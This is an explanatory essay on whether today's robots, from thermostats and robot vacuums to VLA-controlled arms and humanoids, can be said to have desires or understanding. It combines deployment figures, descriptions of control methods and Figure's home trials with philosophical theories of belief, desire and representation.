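# Desires and understanding in the robots now in use

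## Which robots are in use and how they are controlled

A robot is a machine that uses a program to turn sensor readings into movement. The most common robot in homes is the robot vacuum cleaner. When its battery runs low, it stops cleaning and returns to its charging dock, taking another route if a closed door blocks the direct one. Owners say that it "wants" to get home or "knows" where the dock is. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true of a machine, and the answer depends a lot on the machine and what happens inside it.

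In a typical robot vacuum, a circuit measures the battery's voltage. When the voltage drops below a stored threshold, the program switches from cleaning to docking, retrieves the dock's position from a map built on earlier runs, computes a route and drives along it. Over the last metre or so, the vacuum steers by an infrared signal from the dock. If somebody has moved the dock, many models drive to the old spot first, so they must be steering by the stored position rather than by the dock itself. An engineer can explain the whole sequence without mentioning a wish or a belief. When owners talk about the vacuum's wishes and beliefs, are they using convenient shorthand or describing something real about the machine? The answer may be different for a robotaxi, or for a humanoid that takes spoken orders.

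### How many robots there are, and of what kind

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard counts. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives a worldwide stock of 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China. The international standard that IFR (2026) follows defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more programmable axes, which is usually an arm on a fixed base. The work is repetitive. Of the new machines, 59% went to handling parts and to loading and unloading other machines, and 16% to welding and soldering, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

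Service robots do useful work for people or equipment, mostly outside manufacturing. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Consumers bought about 34.2 million service robots, mostly household machines such as robot vacuums. These figures are for one year's sales, whereas the figure of 5 million industrial robots is the total in use. They also come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

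Robotaxis are few by comparison. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company and the leader in the United States, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even so, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

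Humanoids get most of the attention, but their numbers are the least settled. IFR puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 cm and meant for commercial or professional work, at about 7,000. The market-research firm Counterpoint uses a broader definition. It counted 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Some of the uncertainty comes from disagreement over what counts as a humanoid. The largest seller, the Chinese company Agibot, ships some models with a humanlike torso on wheels, and its rival Unitree objects that robots on wheels are not humanoids.

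Analysts also disagree on what humanoids are used for. Counterpoint's shares for the first half of 2026 are 33.6% for entertainment, 27% for research and the production of training data, 19% for guiding visitors, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) states that a competing firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 machines in the same six months and classed over 70% of them as industrial and commercial. The two firms may disagree less than they seem to, because if a robot that dances at a trade fair is "commercial", Counterpoint's shares for everything other than research and data also add up to 70%. On either count, few humanoids do factory work. Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) reports that carmakers testing humanoids usually run fewer than ten.

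### Five kinds of control

It is hard to tell how a robot works from its shape. A robot's controller, which roboticists also call a "policy", is the program or trained network that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers build several quite different kinds of controller and often combine them in one robot. Sometimes a person controls the robot instead.

Most factory arms run a fixed program. An engineer leads the arm through a series of positions, or types them in, and the controller steps through them in order. At each joint a feedback loop compares the measured angle with a target, called the set point, and drives the motor until the difference is close to zero. The loop compensates for friction or a heavy load, but if a part is missing, the arm will go through the welding motions anyway unless someone has fitted a sensor to detect the problem. Tidy surroundings make up for this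 limitation. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops learned controllers, said in 2025 that methods that generalise only weakly can succeed where a robot never leaves one building and its objects sit in known places. Programmers can also link several routines, so that a humanoid walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches and grasps in turn. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* criticises the handoffs between routines as slow and brittle, though Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells the alternative.

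Robot vacuums and many warehouse vehicles rely on mapping and planning. The robot estimates the layout of the place and its own position from the motion of its wheels and readings from a camera or laser scanner. A planner then scores possible routes with a cost function, a formula that might count length or closeness to obstacles, and selects the one with the lowest score. If a shut door blocks that route, the map and scores change, and the planner selects another. Unlike the welding arm's path, the route is not written in advance. Robotaxis are hybrids that also plan but rely heavily on trained networks to recognise other road users and predict their movements.

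Engineers build a learned controller by training a neural network to turn sensor readings into movement, rather than writing the rule themselves. The network learns either from recordings of people doing a task or by trial and error in simulation, where a score called a reward strengthens some behaviours over others. Much current work goes into the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Figure's Helix 02, for example, has three layers. A slow one processes the scene and the words and passes a numerical summary of the task to a faster one, which sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second. Below that, a small network trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion keeps the body balanced, updating 1,000 times a second. Figure says this small network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Other developers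 are building world-action models, controllers trained to predict future images as well as movements. Epoch AI, a research institute, cautions that most demonstrations show robots tuned to specific tasks and settings, and that nobody should assume a skill will transfer unless the developer has shown that it does.

Any of these can be combined with a language model, a network trained to predict text. In some robots the model turns a request such as "clear the table" into a list of steps, each of which calls a routine that another controller carries out. In others it only handles conversation. In a VLA, by contrast, the words enter the same system that generates the movements. Conversation is a selling point for humanoids meant for reception desks and guided tours. ITHome describes the Chinese maker UBTech's entry into this market with a new line built around human looks and natural interaction.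 A visitor who chats with such a robot may learn very little about how it walks, because its speech and walking can come from programs that share almost nothing.

The remaining arrangement is teleoperation, in which a person watches through the robot's cameras and moves its limbs from somewhere else. Surgeons have worked this way for years, from a console near the patient. According to IFR, humanoids at work often need teleoperation too. 1X is taking orders for a home robot, NEO, at $20,000 for early buyers. Market Business News reports that owners will be able to schedule an expert to supervise NEO remotely during chores it can't do on its own. Stumpf mentions that Waymo also needs teleoperators.

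Remote operation can make a person's understanding look like the robot's. Suppose a home robot meets a jammed drawer, stops, takes out the spatula that is blocking it and tries again. If an operator chose those movements, it was the operator who understood the drawer, but film would look the same. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said of a video of household chores that "nothing in this film is teleoperated", according to The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors*. Spectators at a demonstration by the Chinese company XPeng wondered whether there was a human inside the suit, eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* reports. A robot can also do most of a chore itself while a person takes over for the few seconds that are hard. A log of who controlled the robot, and when, is therefore better evidence than footage.

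Fixed programs and planners run most of the robots now at work. I infer this from the jobs the robots do, because IFR sorts them by use and not by controller, but the numbers make it hard to doubt. In 2025 consumers bought nearly 4,900 robots for every full-size humanoid that IFR recorded, though developers also test learned control in other kinds of robot. Trained networks that recognise objects are already common as components, while general-purpose VLAs mostly remain in laboratories and pilots. Market Business News reports that in one such pilot, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid working behind extra safety barriers moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in ten months. In December 2026, Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said humanoids in manufacturing and warehousing were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to ITHome.

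The robots that raise the strongest questions about understanding are rare, and their makers keep the software private. Researchers therefore run most of their tests on openly available models in laboratories. Results from those models may or may not hold for commercial humanoids, and they do not apply to welding arms.

### Figure's trials in 30 homes

Figure announced on 17 September 2026 that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot to work in them "without any new training" (Adcock 2026). The robot's learned controller was a new network, Helix 2.5, and the chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

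Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the strict rules Figure used to test its robot on three household chores. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, at no more than a minute per toy. It had to fold a towel within three minutes, with the four corners meeting to within an inch. On the bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third and leave the cloth smooth. Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person intervened for safety. It had trained the robot for these chores in other places, with other toys, towels and bedding, and did not adjust the network between homes.

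The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also trained a comparison network with the same design and task data but without the initial training on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday work. That network succeeded in 9% of attempts (Levi gives 8.3%). Contributors to Index film themselves cooking, cleaning or stocking shelves, and every 1,000 hours of their video covers 373 tasks in 116 environments, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*.

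These are the company's own numbers and have not been independently peer reviewed, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out. If they are accurate, they show a real advance on robots that work only where their makers collected the data. The robot still failed in nearly half of its attempts at three chores it had been specifically trained for, although the all-or-nothing scoring counts leaving one toy on the carpet the same as doing nothing. The trials did not test language, because Figure used a fixed version of the network for each chore, so the robot did not need to tell "make the bed" from "fold the towels" to succeed. Some general competence with beds and towels did carry over from the videos, but whether that amounts to understanding depends on what the word means.

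### Desire, representation and understanding in plain terms

Manufacturers describe robots in mental terms as freely as owners do. Figure says one layer of Helix 02 "thinks fast", and its *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes robots making "progress toward a shared goal". Such terms need working definitions before anyone can test whether they apply to a machine.

In the plainest sense, a desire is a state that disposes whoever has it to make the world match its content. Someone who wants a window shut tends to do things that will shut it, and tries another way if the catch sticks. The vacuum's docking mode partly fits this pattern, since it keeps moving the vacuum toward the dock when the first route fails. Philosophers dispute whether a desire must also be felt, and the vacuum's behaviour can't settle that question.

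A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides action accordingly and can be wrong about it. The vacuum's map is a good candidate. One point on it stands for the dock, and the vacuum steers by that point. If someone moves the dock, the point is wrong and the vacuum goes to the wrong place. No engineer has labelled any such point in a trained network, so researchers have to search for one.

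Understanding here means using the meaning of a word or the structure of a situation to act correctly when circumstances change. It comes in degrees and can be narrow. For example, a robot vacuum that goes round a closed door uses the layout of the flat, but the same vacuum, if it is an older model, will drive through dog feces on the carpet and spread it from room to room.

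## What it takes to have a desire or to understand

The plain definitions don't specify how much a machine must have inside it before words like "wants" and "understands" apply. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria, and a machine can meet some and not others. Three machines illustrate the differences: a wall thermostat that switches the heating on and off, a robot vacuum with a stored map, and a VLA-controlled arm at a table, instructed to "put the sponge in the bowl".

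### Ascriptions that help people predict

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made the thermostat a standard example in this debate. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguishes whether a statement such as "the machine believes the door is shut" is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

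McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature and on one degree below. He ascribes three beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs this vocabulary to study thermostats, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy. But he sees a modest benefit in being able to describe all thermostats with the same beliefs and goal, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

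McCarthy avoids ascribing beliefs to everything by preferring the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for a machine's behaviour and internal changes. A stone does nothing, so it gets none. He also wants the beliefs to be fairly consistent, to change in response to observation, and to combine with goals so that the machine does what it believes will achieve them. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car.

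A fault in McCarthy's own heating shows how the method can be useful. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered which thermostat had a false belief. Neither did, but a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Nothing in the system registered the failure, so he saw no reason to say the controller knew it couldn't. A robot vacuum that detects a jammed wheel, stops and alerts its owner has something closer to that knowledge. Beliefs also explain more in the vacuum's case. "It believes the dock is by the sofa" explains both its detour round a closed door and its trip to the wrong place after somebody moves the dock.

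The VLA-driven arm is a harder case. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose structure people barely know. A VLA may have billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read them as a program. The description "it takes the lemon for the sponge" would therefore be very useful, but it is also hard to check.

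The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "True Believers" (1981) that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. To take this stance, one assumes that a system is rational, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. One can instead predict behaviour from the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what the system's parts are supposed to do, which he calls the design stance.

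The assumption of rationality gives the method its content, because without it any behaviour would fit some combination of belief and desire. The assumption also makes it possible for the method to fail. An owner who supposes that a vacuum wants a clean carpet will predict that it steers round dog feces, and with an older model that prediction is badly wrong. The owner can explain the failure by adding that the vacuum doesn't know about the feces, but after enough such additions it is simpler to describe the sensors, which means going back to the design stance.

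Critics object that this makes belief a mere convenience, since even a lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that the story about the lectern predicts nothing that people couldn't predict without it, whereas in other cases the intentional stance often improves prediction. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if it allows the data to be compressed, meaning described more briefly than by a full list, even with some errors. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) stresses that Dennett therefore denied being an anti-realist. He thought the stance worked because it identified patterns that people would otherwise miss.

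A robot vacuum may take hundreds of different routes to its dock, and they all fit the single sentence that it goes back to the dock when its battery is low. A thermostat's behaviour can be summarised just as briefly, but the rule for its switch is as short as any sentence about its wishes, so mentioning wishes adds nothing. Whether it is useful to say that a robot arm "wants the sponge in the bowl" depends on how the arm behaves in trials. The sentence summarises many different movements if the arm finds the sponge wherever it lies and tries another grip when the first one slips. It gives wrong predictions if the arm makes the same sweep wherever the sponge is.

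### Representations and their functions

Many philosophers think that being able to predict a system's behavior by attributing desires or understanding to it is not enough for it to have them, because two systems could behave alike while working quite differently inside. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan look for internal representations, and hold that a state represents something only if it has the function of doing so.

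Dretske began with information. Smoke carries information about fire because, in normal conditions, there is no smoke without fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), he held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, so it can't by itself explain error. Function explains how error is possible. A fuel gauge has the job of indicating how much fuel is in the tank and keeps that job when the needle sticks, which is why a stuck gauge can be wrong.

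For Millikan, a thing's function depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier hearts survive and be copied. Likewise, an internal state represents whatever it had to correspond to in the past for the mechanisms using it to succeed. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of the toad, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects because such states helped its ancestors catch flies. Philosophers still argue about whether these states represent flies or just small, dark, moving things, since the two usually went together in the ancestors' surroundings.

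A lamp under a thermostat can make it register a warm room when the room is cold. This is a real error, given what the device is for, but the device's function comes from its designers. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that the source of the function is crucial. An engineer connects a metal strip to the furnace because the strip indicates temperature, so that fact explains the engineer's action. When an animal learns, its own experience connects the indicator to the movement, and Dretske speaks of belief only in such cases.

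The robot vacuum's map is much richer. Its points are arranged in the same way as the walls and furniture, as structural theories of representation require, and it can show one chair in the wrong place and the rest correctly. The vacuum also fills in the map on its own. But programmers decided what the map would control, so the vacuum fails Dretske's criterion for the same reason the thermostat does.

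Training a VLA adjusts its weights to reduce errors, and any representations emerge along the way, without anyone deciding what its internal states will stand for. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing about language models, argue that such training is similar enough to natural selection to confer functions, because it retains weights that reduce error much as evolution retains traits that raise fitness. Weight changes, unlike mutations, are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant to a theory of function. Their argument also applies to VLAs, which are trained in a similar way.

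It is still unclear which function the training gave the state. Suppose the sponge lay on a blue mat in every training recording. A state that responded to blue would have reduced the errors just as much as one that responded to sponges, so the arm might contain a state whose function is to track the mat. This is the same as the puzzle about the toad, but here researchers can remove the mat and see what the arm does.

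Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, set stricter conditions. As Shevlin summarises them, thinking requires representations with parts that can recombine, and the meaning of the whole must depend on the parts and their arrangement. The thermostat's three states have no such parts. A robot arm would show little sign of meeting these conditions if it could follow "put the sponge in the bowl" but not "put the bowl on the sponge", even though it could lift both objects.

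### What makes a state a desire

A state can represent how things are without being a desire. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if both include butter and the shopper bought margarine, he made a mistake in what he bought, and the detective made one in what he wrote. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and with a desire it is the other way round.

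In 1987 Michael Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by what they tend to do. When someone perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose them to bring it about. By that standard, a thermostat's temperature reading resembles a belief and its set point resembles a desire, because the reading changes when the room cools and the set point doesn't. In a robot vacuum, the map changes with new sensor readings while the destination stays fixed. The arm's instruction also stays fixed while the camera images change, but people give the arm that instruction, which leaves open whether the network contains a lasting target of its own.

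Theories of desire disagree about what a desire requires besides direction of fit. On one widely held view, a desire is a disposition to act. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines belief and desire together: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition allows for mistaken beliefs. A vacuum that drives to the dock's old position still counts as wanting to reach the dock, because it would get there if its map were right. The thermostat also counts as wanting to warm the room, because it closes a switch that would do so if the reading were correct and the heating worked.

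Having a desire may take more than a disposition to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he has no interest in hearing anything and sees nothing good in what he does. He has the disposition, but it is odd to say that he wants the radios on in the way other people want things. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the weather but have no disposition to act at all. If such creatures are possible, desire doesn't require a disposition to act.

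Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) distinguishes three things that normally go together in desire: motivation, pleasure and reward. Schroeder argues that reward is the essential one. He uses "reward" to mean a signal that drives a certain kind of learning, with or without any feeling. In humans, he identifies this signal with the activity of cells that release dopamine. On this theory, wanting one's team to win means being built so that representing a win tends to produce the signal. Motivation and pleasure are typical effects of desire.

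Pleasure-based theories hold that to want something is to be disposed to enjoy having it and to feel bad about lacking it. Schroeder disagrees because he thinks pleasure is how a creature registers that its desires are being satisfied better than it expected, which means the creature must already have desires.

These theories have sharply different implications for robots. Thermostats and ordinary robot vacuums have no reward signal, so on Schroeder's theory they want nothing, however persistently they act. The same is true of a VLA that has learned only by imitating recordings of people. Some controllers learn from a reward score, but if engineers switch the learning off before the robot goes to work, nothing it then achieves is a reward in Schroeder's sense. A robot that kept learning on the job, from a score that depended on its own representation of the result, would come closer to having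 desires. On a pleasure-based theory, none of these machines has desires unless it can feel, and there is no good evidence that any of them can.

### Whether an unfelt desire counts

People have many desires they aren't currently feeling. A sleeping parent still wants her children to be well, and Shevlin points out that psychologists routinely talk about unconscious motivations. But these examples involve beings that can feel, so they don't show that something that never feels anything could have a desire. Action-based theories allow this possibility, pleasure-based theories rule it out, and Schroeder's theory allows it in principle, since his reward signal is not itself a feeling.

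Whether robots have desires could matter morally. According to one theory of well-being, someone's life goes better when their desires are satisfied and worse when those desires are frustrated. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this theory as a reason to ask whether AI systems have desires, though they add that the capacity to be harmed may also require consciousness. If harm didn't require consciousness, and desires were only dispositions to act, then shutting a door between a robot vacuum and its dock would harm the vacuum a little, and opening a window in winter would wrong the thermostat, conclusions that very few people will accept.

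McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, tie moral status to mental abilities, especially sentience, the capacity for sensations such as pain. If a robot could suffer, they argue, it would have moral rights and the law should protect those rights. They see no sign of such robots, and they think a Roomba has no more moral rights than an old-fashioned push vacuum cleaner.

McLaughlin and Rose also deny that any machine of the time could think. That claim predates current VLAs and language models, and it is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's far more generous approach to belief. But the verdict on the Roomba doesn't depend on it. One can grant that a vacuum has a desire in the action-based sense, deny that it feels anything, and conclude that frustrating the desire does it no harm. A minority of philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, think that a being with rich enough aims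 could matter morally even if it felt nothing, but a single set point or docking routine is probably not rich enough.

McLaughlin and Rose ask researchers who use mental words in a technical sense to say so. This is especially good advice for "desire", because the sense in which a robot vacuum most plausibly has desires is also the sense that gives people the least reason to sympathize with it.

### Performance, models and conscious grasp

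"Understand" is similarly ambiguous. Sometimes it only means performing correctly, as when the arm puts the sponge in the bowl when asked. In a more demanding sense, it means having a model of the situation that one can use to cope when something changes. People also use it for the conscious experience of grasping something, such as when the point of a proof suddenly becomes clear.

An experiment on a small network shows that a system can perform well on its training examples without having a usable model of the task. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it was effectively mapping numbers onto a circle and adding them there, and it got the new ones right. It got every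 training example right with both methods, so its score on those examples could not have shown which method it was using.

A robot's success on a familiar task is weak evidence that it has a model. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes are better evidence than repeated success in one laboratory, but they also measured only performance, so they don't show what the network had learned about towels.

McCarthy thought understanding should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which answers to questions can be deduced. He saw no need to say that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold", even though it believes the room is too cold, because the internal structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps calling for heat. It has no state for windows or heat loss. A robot vacuum has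 a usable map of the floor plan, but the map contains no information about why anyone wants the floor clean.

Having a model is also a matter of degree. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a scheme by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz that distinguishes forming concepts, tracking particular facts that connect them, and finding compact principles that unify the facts. For the arm, this might mean having a state that stands for sponges, tracking that the sponge is now left of the bowl, and having a general principle about containers that would let it predict that a sponge will fall out of an upturned bowl. An arm could have a state for sponges without having any general principle about containers.

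The conscious sense is the hardest to test. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he finds meaningless, is persuasive largely because something seems to be missing even when the answers are perfect. But nobody has a test that would detect conscious understanding in a thermostat, a robot vacuum or a robot arm, so experiments on robots can address only performance and models.

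Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" mental concepts from "deep" ones. Shallow concepts, such as belief and desire, apply to a state because of what it does, largely regardless of how the system works inside, while deep concepts, such as pain and nausea, depend on particular mechanisms. He compares this with ordinary verbs, borrowing a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. English speakers happily say that aeroplanes fly but hesitate to say that submarines swim, a difference in usage that has no bearing on fluid mechanics. "Understand" looks shallow when it means performance or a usable model, and deep when it means conscious grasp, so two people can disagree about whether a robot understands while agreeing about everything it does.

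### Arguments from the debate on language models

Philosophers have recently repeated these disputes over chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments against ascribing minds to language models. Two of its four authors work at Google, which develops such models.

One argument is that the models succeed on a task but fail on slight variations of it, so they can't have the ability that the success suggested. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence but say that other explanations may fit better. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, not as separate letters. That is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two"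 without noticing that it was Noah.

Both the argument and the reply apply to robots. If the arm fails whenever the mat is green, that is evidence that it hasn't learned about sponges, but dropping the sponge because its gripper is wet is almost no evidence of what it understands. A fair test therefore has to separate failures of the gripper and camera from failures to use the instruction or the scene.

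The other argument is that, given how the models work or came about, they "just" multiply matrices or predict the next word, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to them. Shevlin replies that a system can be correctly described at several levels, as humans are in neuroscience and psychology. Grzankowski and colleagues add that "it multiplies matrices" is true whatever the model outputs, so it can't be used to predict a specific output, while a claim about beliefs can be used to predict what a model will do next.

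This reply works well for a VLA, whose workings are about as hard to read as a language model's. It doesn't work for the thermostat, because a short and complete mechanical explanation predicts every click of the switch, so attributing beliefs to it really does add nothing. The vacuum is in between, because its program is readable but long, and an owner who predicts its behavior from its goal will usually be right.

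Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people may ascribe belief and desire to language models when they use the words in an undemanding sense, but should be much more cautious about consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence that language models have internal representations strong. They leave open whether a model has stable desires, noting that small changes of wording can alter its behaviour, that users set its goals, and that each session typically starts afresh.

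Some of these doubts weaken for robots. The arm has the senses and limbs that a text-only model lacks, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves cite a Google system that combined a language model with a robotic arm and could fetch a bag of crisps on request. The vacuum's tendency to dock is far more stable than a chatbot's aims, since it appears on every run. The doubt about borrowed goals, if anything, gets stronger, because the arm has no task until somebody supplies one and the vacuum's task was chosen by programmers.

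The simpler machines' narrow range also counts against them. Shevlin considers the objection that if language models have beliefs, then so do chess computers, a conclusion Dennett was happy to accept. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to the game, while a language model's cover almost every subject and combine freely, so it may be scientifically useful to group language models with people in a way that it isn't for chess computers. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence and readiness to combine with other beliefs. By those measures, the vacuum belongs with the chess computer. Where a VLA falls depends on how much of what it learned still guides its movements when the scene or the instruction is new.

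The table applies each criterion to the three machines, on the assumption that the arm has stopped learning.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | VLA-driven arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful ascription of beliefs and goals (McCarthy) | Legitimate, but hardly useful | Legitimate and useful | Useful, but hard to check |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Works, but adds nothing to the switch's rule | Works for navigation, fails for some kinds of dirt | Depends on whether its movements adapt to the goal |
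| State with a function that can misfire (Dretske, Millikan) | Yes, with a function from its designers | Yes, in more detail, with a function from its designers | Probably, through training, but what the state stands for needs testing |
| Desire as a disposition to act (Stalnaker) | Yes, minimally | Yes, for docking | Yes, if it corrects its course towards the result |
| Desire as reward (Schroeder) | No | No | No |
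| Desire as a disposition to pleasure | No evidence of feeling | No evidence of feeling | No evidence of feeling |
| Understanding as correct performance | Yes, in one narrow task | Yes, for much of its navigation | Often, on tasks close to its training |
| Understanding as a usable model | No | Yes, of the floor plan | Open, and may differ from one VLA to another |
| Understanding as conscious grasp | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

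## How a robot is given its goals

A thermostat's goal is a number on a dial, while the VLA-driven arm gets its goal from a typed sentence. Engineers can also put a goal in a formula, a list or a training procedure, and many robots combine several of these. Where the goal is specified determines who can change it, how soon a change affects the robot's behaviour, and what the robot does if someone removes the goal.

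### Set points

A robot's joint needs finer control than a thermostat's switch can give, and many robots use a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which calculates the motor's turning force, or torque, many times a second:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × speed of the joint

The target angle is the set point. The first term pushes the joint towards it, harder the further away the joint is, and the second brakes the joint so that it doesn't swing past. Engineers choose the constants Kp and Kd. If Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian, a motionless joint 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target gets a push of 20 newton-metres. A steady load of 5 newton-metres holds the joint 0.05 radians short of the target, because there the push and the load cancel out. Many controllers add a third term that grows for as long as an error lasts, which closes this gap and which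 an onlooker might call trying harder. If an engineer sets Kp to zero, the brake still works, but nothing pushes the joint towards a target, and the arm sinks under its own weight.

On a welding arm, an engineer enters the set points in advance. On many newer robots, a trained network produces them as the robot moves. Liu and Li (2026), in *Learning Slope-Adaptive Whole-Body Locomotion for Humanoid Robots in Roofing Construction*, trained a network that sends target angles to the 29 joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid 50 times a second, and PD controllers track those angles. The four-legged machine in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) gets new targets 100 times a second. *Booster Gym* (2025), a system for training humanoids to walk, also uses a network to set targets for PD controllers, because this makes the real robot more stable than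 letting the network control torque directly.

A robot can also behave as if it had a set point without storing one. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), researchers kicked a four-legged Unitree Go1 three times, harder each time, and compared its trunk height with the normal height it should return to. The trained network controlling the robot might contain something that works as a target height, or it might only have learned leg movements that happen to restore the height, and a graph of the robot recovering can't show which.

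### Cost functions

A user or fleet-management software usually sets a planner's destination, while engineers write the cost function that ranks the routes.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A is 10 m long but passes near a person, which carries a penalty of 3. Route B is 14 m long and has no penalty. Each route's score is its length in metres plus w times its penalty, where w is a weight that an engineer chose, and the robot takes the route with the lower score. At w = 1, A scores 13 and B scores 14, so the robot takes A. At w = 2, A scores 16 and B still scores 14, so the robot takes B. The choice changes at w = 4/3, where both routes score 14.

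The robot's apparent consideration for the person comes from one number, the weight w. At w = 2, the robot will go up to 6 m out of its way to avoid the person, so if route B were 17 m long, it would take route A again. At w = 0, the person has no effect on the robot's choice. The same is true at any weight if the camera misses the person, because the penalty is never added. Without a cost function, the planner could still find routes to the destination but would have no basis for choosing between them.

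An engineer who changes w can see the effect the next time the robot plans a route. Foreseeing everything the formula should include is harder. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers tend to have particular scenarios in mind, and that the same objective can produce unwanted behaviour in new ones, such as on unfamiliar terrain. If the delivery robot's formula has no term for wet floors, it scores a freshly mopped corridor the same as a dry one.

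"Inverse Reward Design" proposes treating the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. The software infers which true objectives could have led someone to write that formula for the scenarios they had considered, and plans cautiously where those objectives might differ. In the paper's tests, this helped reduce harmful side effects. A robot that worked this way would take its written objective less literally, but it would still get its aims from the designer.

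### Belief-desire-intention software

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software looks more like a description of desires than a set point or a cost function does, because its programmers call parts of the program beliefs, desires and intentions. The approach began with a theory of how people plan, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. As *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff then gave beliefs, goals and intentions a precise logic. They also described an abstract interpreter, a program that works through an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) calls this interpreter the basis of current BDI systems.

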